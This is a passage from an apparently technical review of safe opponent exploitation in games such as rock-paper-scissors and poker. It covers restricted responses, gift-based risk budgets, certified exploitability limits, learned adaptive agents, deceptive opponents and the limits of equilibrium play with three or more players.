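Johanson and colleagues prove that no policy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the response does. If one did, it would do better in the modified game, because it would earn more when the opponent follows the model and lose no more when the opponent plays freely. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the response is safe for every $p$, so the designer has to calculate the response's exploitability and choose $p$ accordingly. The method also needs a model and a way to solve the modified game.

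With a single value of $p$, the agent trusts all parts of the model equally. To handle incomplete data, Johanson and Bowling's *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* uses a separate value for each information state, so the agent can trust the model more where it has seen more of the opponent's play.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, limit the agent's total risk over a series of games. Their method relies on *gifts*, which are mistakes that cost the opponent something even against an equilibrium policy. One version keeps a running allowance $k$, which starts at 0:

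1. Among all policies with an exploitability of at most $k$, play the one that earns the most against the model.
2. See what the opponent does, and calculate the average result of the agent's policy against that action.
3. Add this result to $k$, after subtracting the game's value, which is the agent's average result at equilibrium.

The calculation uses the average result so that a lucky win doesn't count as a gift.

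Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every action averages 0 against the equilibrium policy. The allowance stays at 0, and the agent never exploits an opponent who always plays rock. The version with a fourth option, to concede and usually pay the opponent 0.1, does allow gifts. Suppose the agent's model predicts rock:

| Round | Allowance | Rock / paper / scissors | Opponent's action | Average result | New allowance |
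|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | rock | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | concede | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 33% / 43% / 23% | rock | +0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 33% / 63% / 3% | rock | +0.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 5% / 95% / 0% | scissors | −0.9 | 0 |

When the opponent switches to scissors, the agent loses everything it had gained, but it doesn't fall below the 0 that an equilibrium policy guarantees. The method ensures this against any opponent, even if the agent's model of the opponent is wrong.

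The bookkeeping requires an exact equilibrium, which nobody has for large games. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) replaces the game's value with the worst-case result of the agent's starting policy, and guarantees that the adapting agent does no worse than that. This suits an imperfect self-play agent, but the guarantee is weak if the agent is very exploitable, and the method still requires calculating the worst case.

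Safety doesn't ensure a profit either. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, point out that Ganzfried and Sandholm prove no lower limit on what their method earns from a weak opponent. Müller and colleagues' algorithm mixes the equilibrium policy with a learning algorithm, whose weight starts very small and doubles each time the equilibrium policy does much worse than some alternative. If the equilibrium uses every action, the agent's expected loss over the whole match is at most the gap between the best and worst results of a single round. As the match gets longer, its average winnings from a fixed opponent also approach those of a best response.

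The match may have to be very long. With the settings in the proof, an agent that played 10,000 rounds against always-rock would end with only about 7% of the weight on the learning algorithm.

### Checking each policy before playing it

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) combines restricted responses with a direct safety check. The agent counts the opponent's actions in Leduc poker and changes its model of the opponent only when it is statistically confident that a frequency differs from equilibrium play. It periodically computes restricted responses for several values of $p$. It calculates the exact exploitability of each response it considers and plays that response only if the exploitability is within a fixed limit, set to 0.15 chips per hand.

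Against 24 scripted opponents, the agent eventually gained 6.2 times as much as an agent that stayed at equilibrium until it had enough evidence to switch completely. Another agent used the same estimates but randomly mixed an equilibrium policy with a best response to its model of the opponent. Its exploitability was 2.04 chips per hand, more than 13 times the budget.

The check doesn't use the model, so a wrong model can reduce the agent's profit but can't push its risk over the budget. However, the budget applies to each hand, so over an 800-hand match, an opponent who always knew the agent's current policy could win up to 120 chips more than at equilibrium. The gift method, by contrast, lets an opponent take back only what the agent has gained. Li and Huang's agent also needs an exact best-response calculation at every check, which is impossible in games such as Dota 2.

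To learn about an opponent, an agent may have to try actions it wouldn't otherwise choose. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies a similar limit to this probing, so that even the policies used for it keep their worst-case result above a fixed level.

### Learning to adapt

In larger games, designers can train the agent to adapt. Continuing to run PPO during a match would usually be too slow, since learning to beat a single opponent can take millions of steps. A policy with memory can instead adapt without changing its parameters. Its network receives the match history as input, and training rewards it for using that history to play well against many different opponents. Some agents also have an explicit *opponent model*, a part of the network trained to predict what the opponent will do.

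Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, trained such an agent for Leduc poker. It records how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in several kinds of situation. It trained against 50 opponents, made by altering an equilibrium policy in systematic ways, and learned to imitate a mixture of equilibrium play and the best response to each opponent. The researchers then tested it on 12 new opponents over 9,000 hands each. The table shows some of the results, in big blinds per hand:

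| New opponent | Opponent's exploitability | Agent's gain over an equilibrium policy |
|---|---|---|
| Raises far too often | 1.26 | +0.82 |
| Plays too many hands, aggressively | 0.60 | +0.19 |
| Folds much too often | 0.48 | +0.08 |
| Calls somewhat too often | 0.23 | −0.17 |
| Plays the equilibrium policy | 0 | −0.05 |

The average gain against the 12 opponents was 0.106, but only 0.04 without the most exploitable one. The agent lost to the opponent who called too often. Caen and colleagues suggest it lost because it bluffed too much against a player who rarely folds.

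These opponents were new to the agent but came from the same procedure as its training opponents, so the test provides little evidence about how it would handle unfamiliar styles. Caen and colleagues also describe the agent's small loss to the equilibrium policy as a sign of near-equilibrium safety, but this is weak evidence because they did not train an exploiter against the agent.

Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, tested an agent that predicts which piece of food its opponent is heading for. Two players compete for food on an 11×11 grid and can see only nearby squares. The agent uses a deep Q-network, not PPO. Against a food-seeking opponent it had not trained with, it did better than the same learner without predictions, by 0.31 to 0.52 pieces of food. In well-trained cases, this advantage disappeared against an opponent that could see the whole grid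 and chased the agent instead of the food. The model had learned to predict where an opponent would go for food, which did not help against an opponent with a different aim.

Petran and Edelkamp also switched off the predictions after training. The agent kept its advantage on the map with denser food, so the predictions had helped mainly by making training steadier. An agent trained with an opponent model can therefore do better against unknown opponents without adapting to them during play.

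### Feeding the agent a false pattern

An agent that adapts in a predictable way gives its opponent a new way to attack it. Suppose an agent has trained at rock-paper-scissors against three kinds of opponent, all equally common. Each plays a favourite action 80% of the time and the other two 10% each. The agent learns to work out which kind it faces and play the best reply. Once it has identified the opponent, it wins an average of 0.7 per round.

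A deceptive opponent can beat this agent by repeating three moves:

1. It plays rock. The agent has no reason to prefer any action, so the average result is 0.
2. The agent now expects more rock and plays paper. The opponent plays scissors and wins.
3. The agent has seen one rock and one scissors. Its best choice is rock, which ties with rock and beats scissors. The opponent plays paper and wins.

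The agent has now seen each action once, so the evidence cancels out and the opponent can repeat the cycle. The opponent wins an average of 0.67 per round for as long as the match lasts, while an equilibrium policy would lose nothing on average. The agent reasons perfectly about the opponents it trained against, but none of them chose their actions to mislead it.

In poker, an opponent can play a false pattern in small pots until the agent adapts to it, then exploit that adaptation in a large pot. The opponent doesn't need to understand how the agent adapts. A policy with memory is still a fixed rule that maps match histories to actions, so an opponent can train against a frozen copy of it, treating each match rather than each game as one episode.

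*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) treats protection against deceptive opponents and tolerance of ordinary modelling errors as separate requirements, and notes that most earlier methods meet only one. The gift method and Li and Huang's budget both limit how much a deceptive opponent can win, but training against varied opponents does not.

### Three or more players

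All these guarantees hold only in two-player zero-sum games. With three or more players, an agent can play its part of an equilibrium and still lose heavily.

In one simple game, three players each choose heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player pays each of them 1. Everyone flipping a fair coin is an equilibrium, in which each player averages 0. But if the other two always choose heads, an agent that flips a coin is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of 1 per round.

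The other two players may have learned to choose heads without conspiring, since "everyone chooses heads" is also an equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can safely play its side of one equilibrium against an opponent playing its side of another, but in this game doing so lowers its payoff. Ganzfried (2022) warns in *Safe Equilibrium* that an equilibrium strategy can earn very little when the others are irrational or follow a different equilibrium.

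Adaptation can therefore protect an agent in games with several players. An agent that notices the others always choosing heads can do the same and stop losing. But if the other two secretly agree on a random choice before each round, the agent will be the odd one out half the time and lose an average of 1 per round, whatever policy it uses, fixed or adaptive.

Ganzfried notes that an agent plays extremely cautiously if it instead assumes that everyone is trying to hurt it. His proposed *safe equilibrium* assumes that opponents behave rationally with some probability and could do anything otherwise, much as a restricted Nash response relies only partly on its model of the opponent. Jeary and Turrini describe the choice of an optimal strategy as an open question even in very small zero-sum games with several players.

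Tests of such agents should include opponents that cooperate against them. The exploiters of Solly, the Liar's Poker agent, were trained one at a time, so their results don't measure how much two could win by working together.
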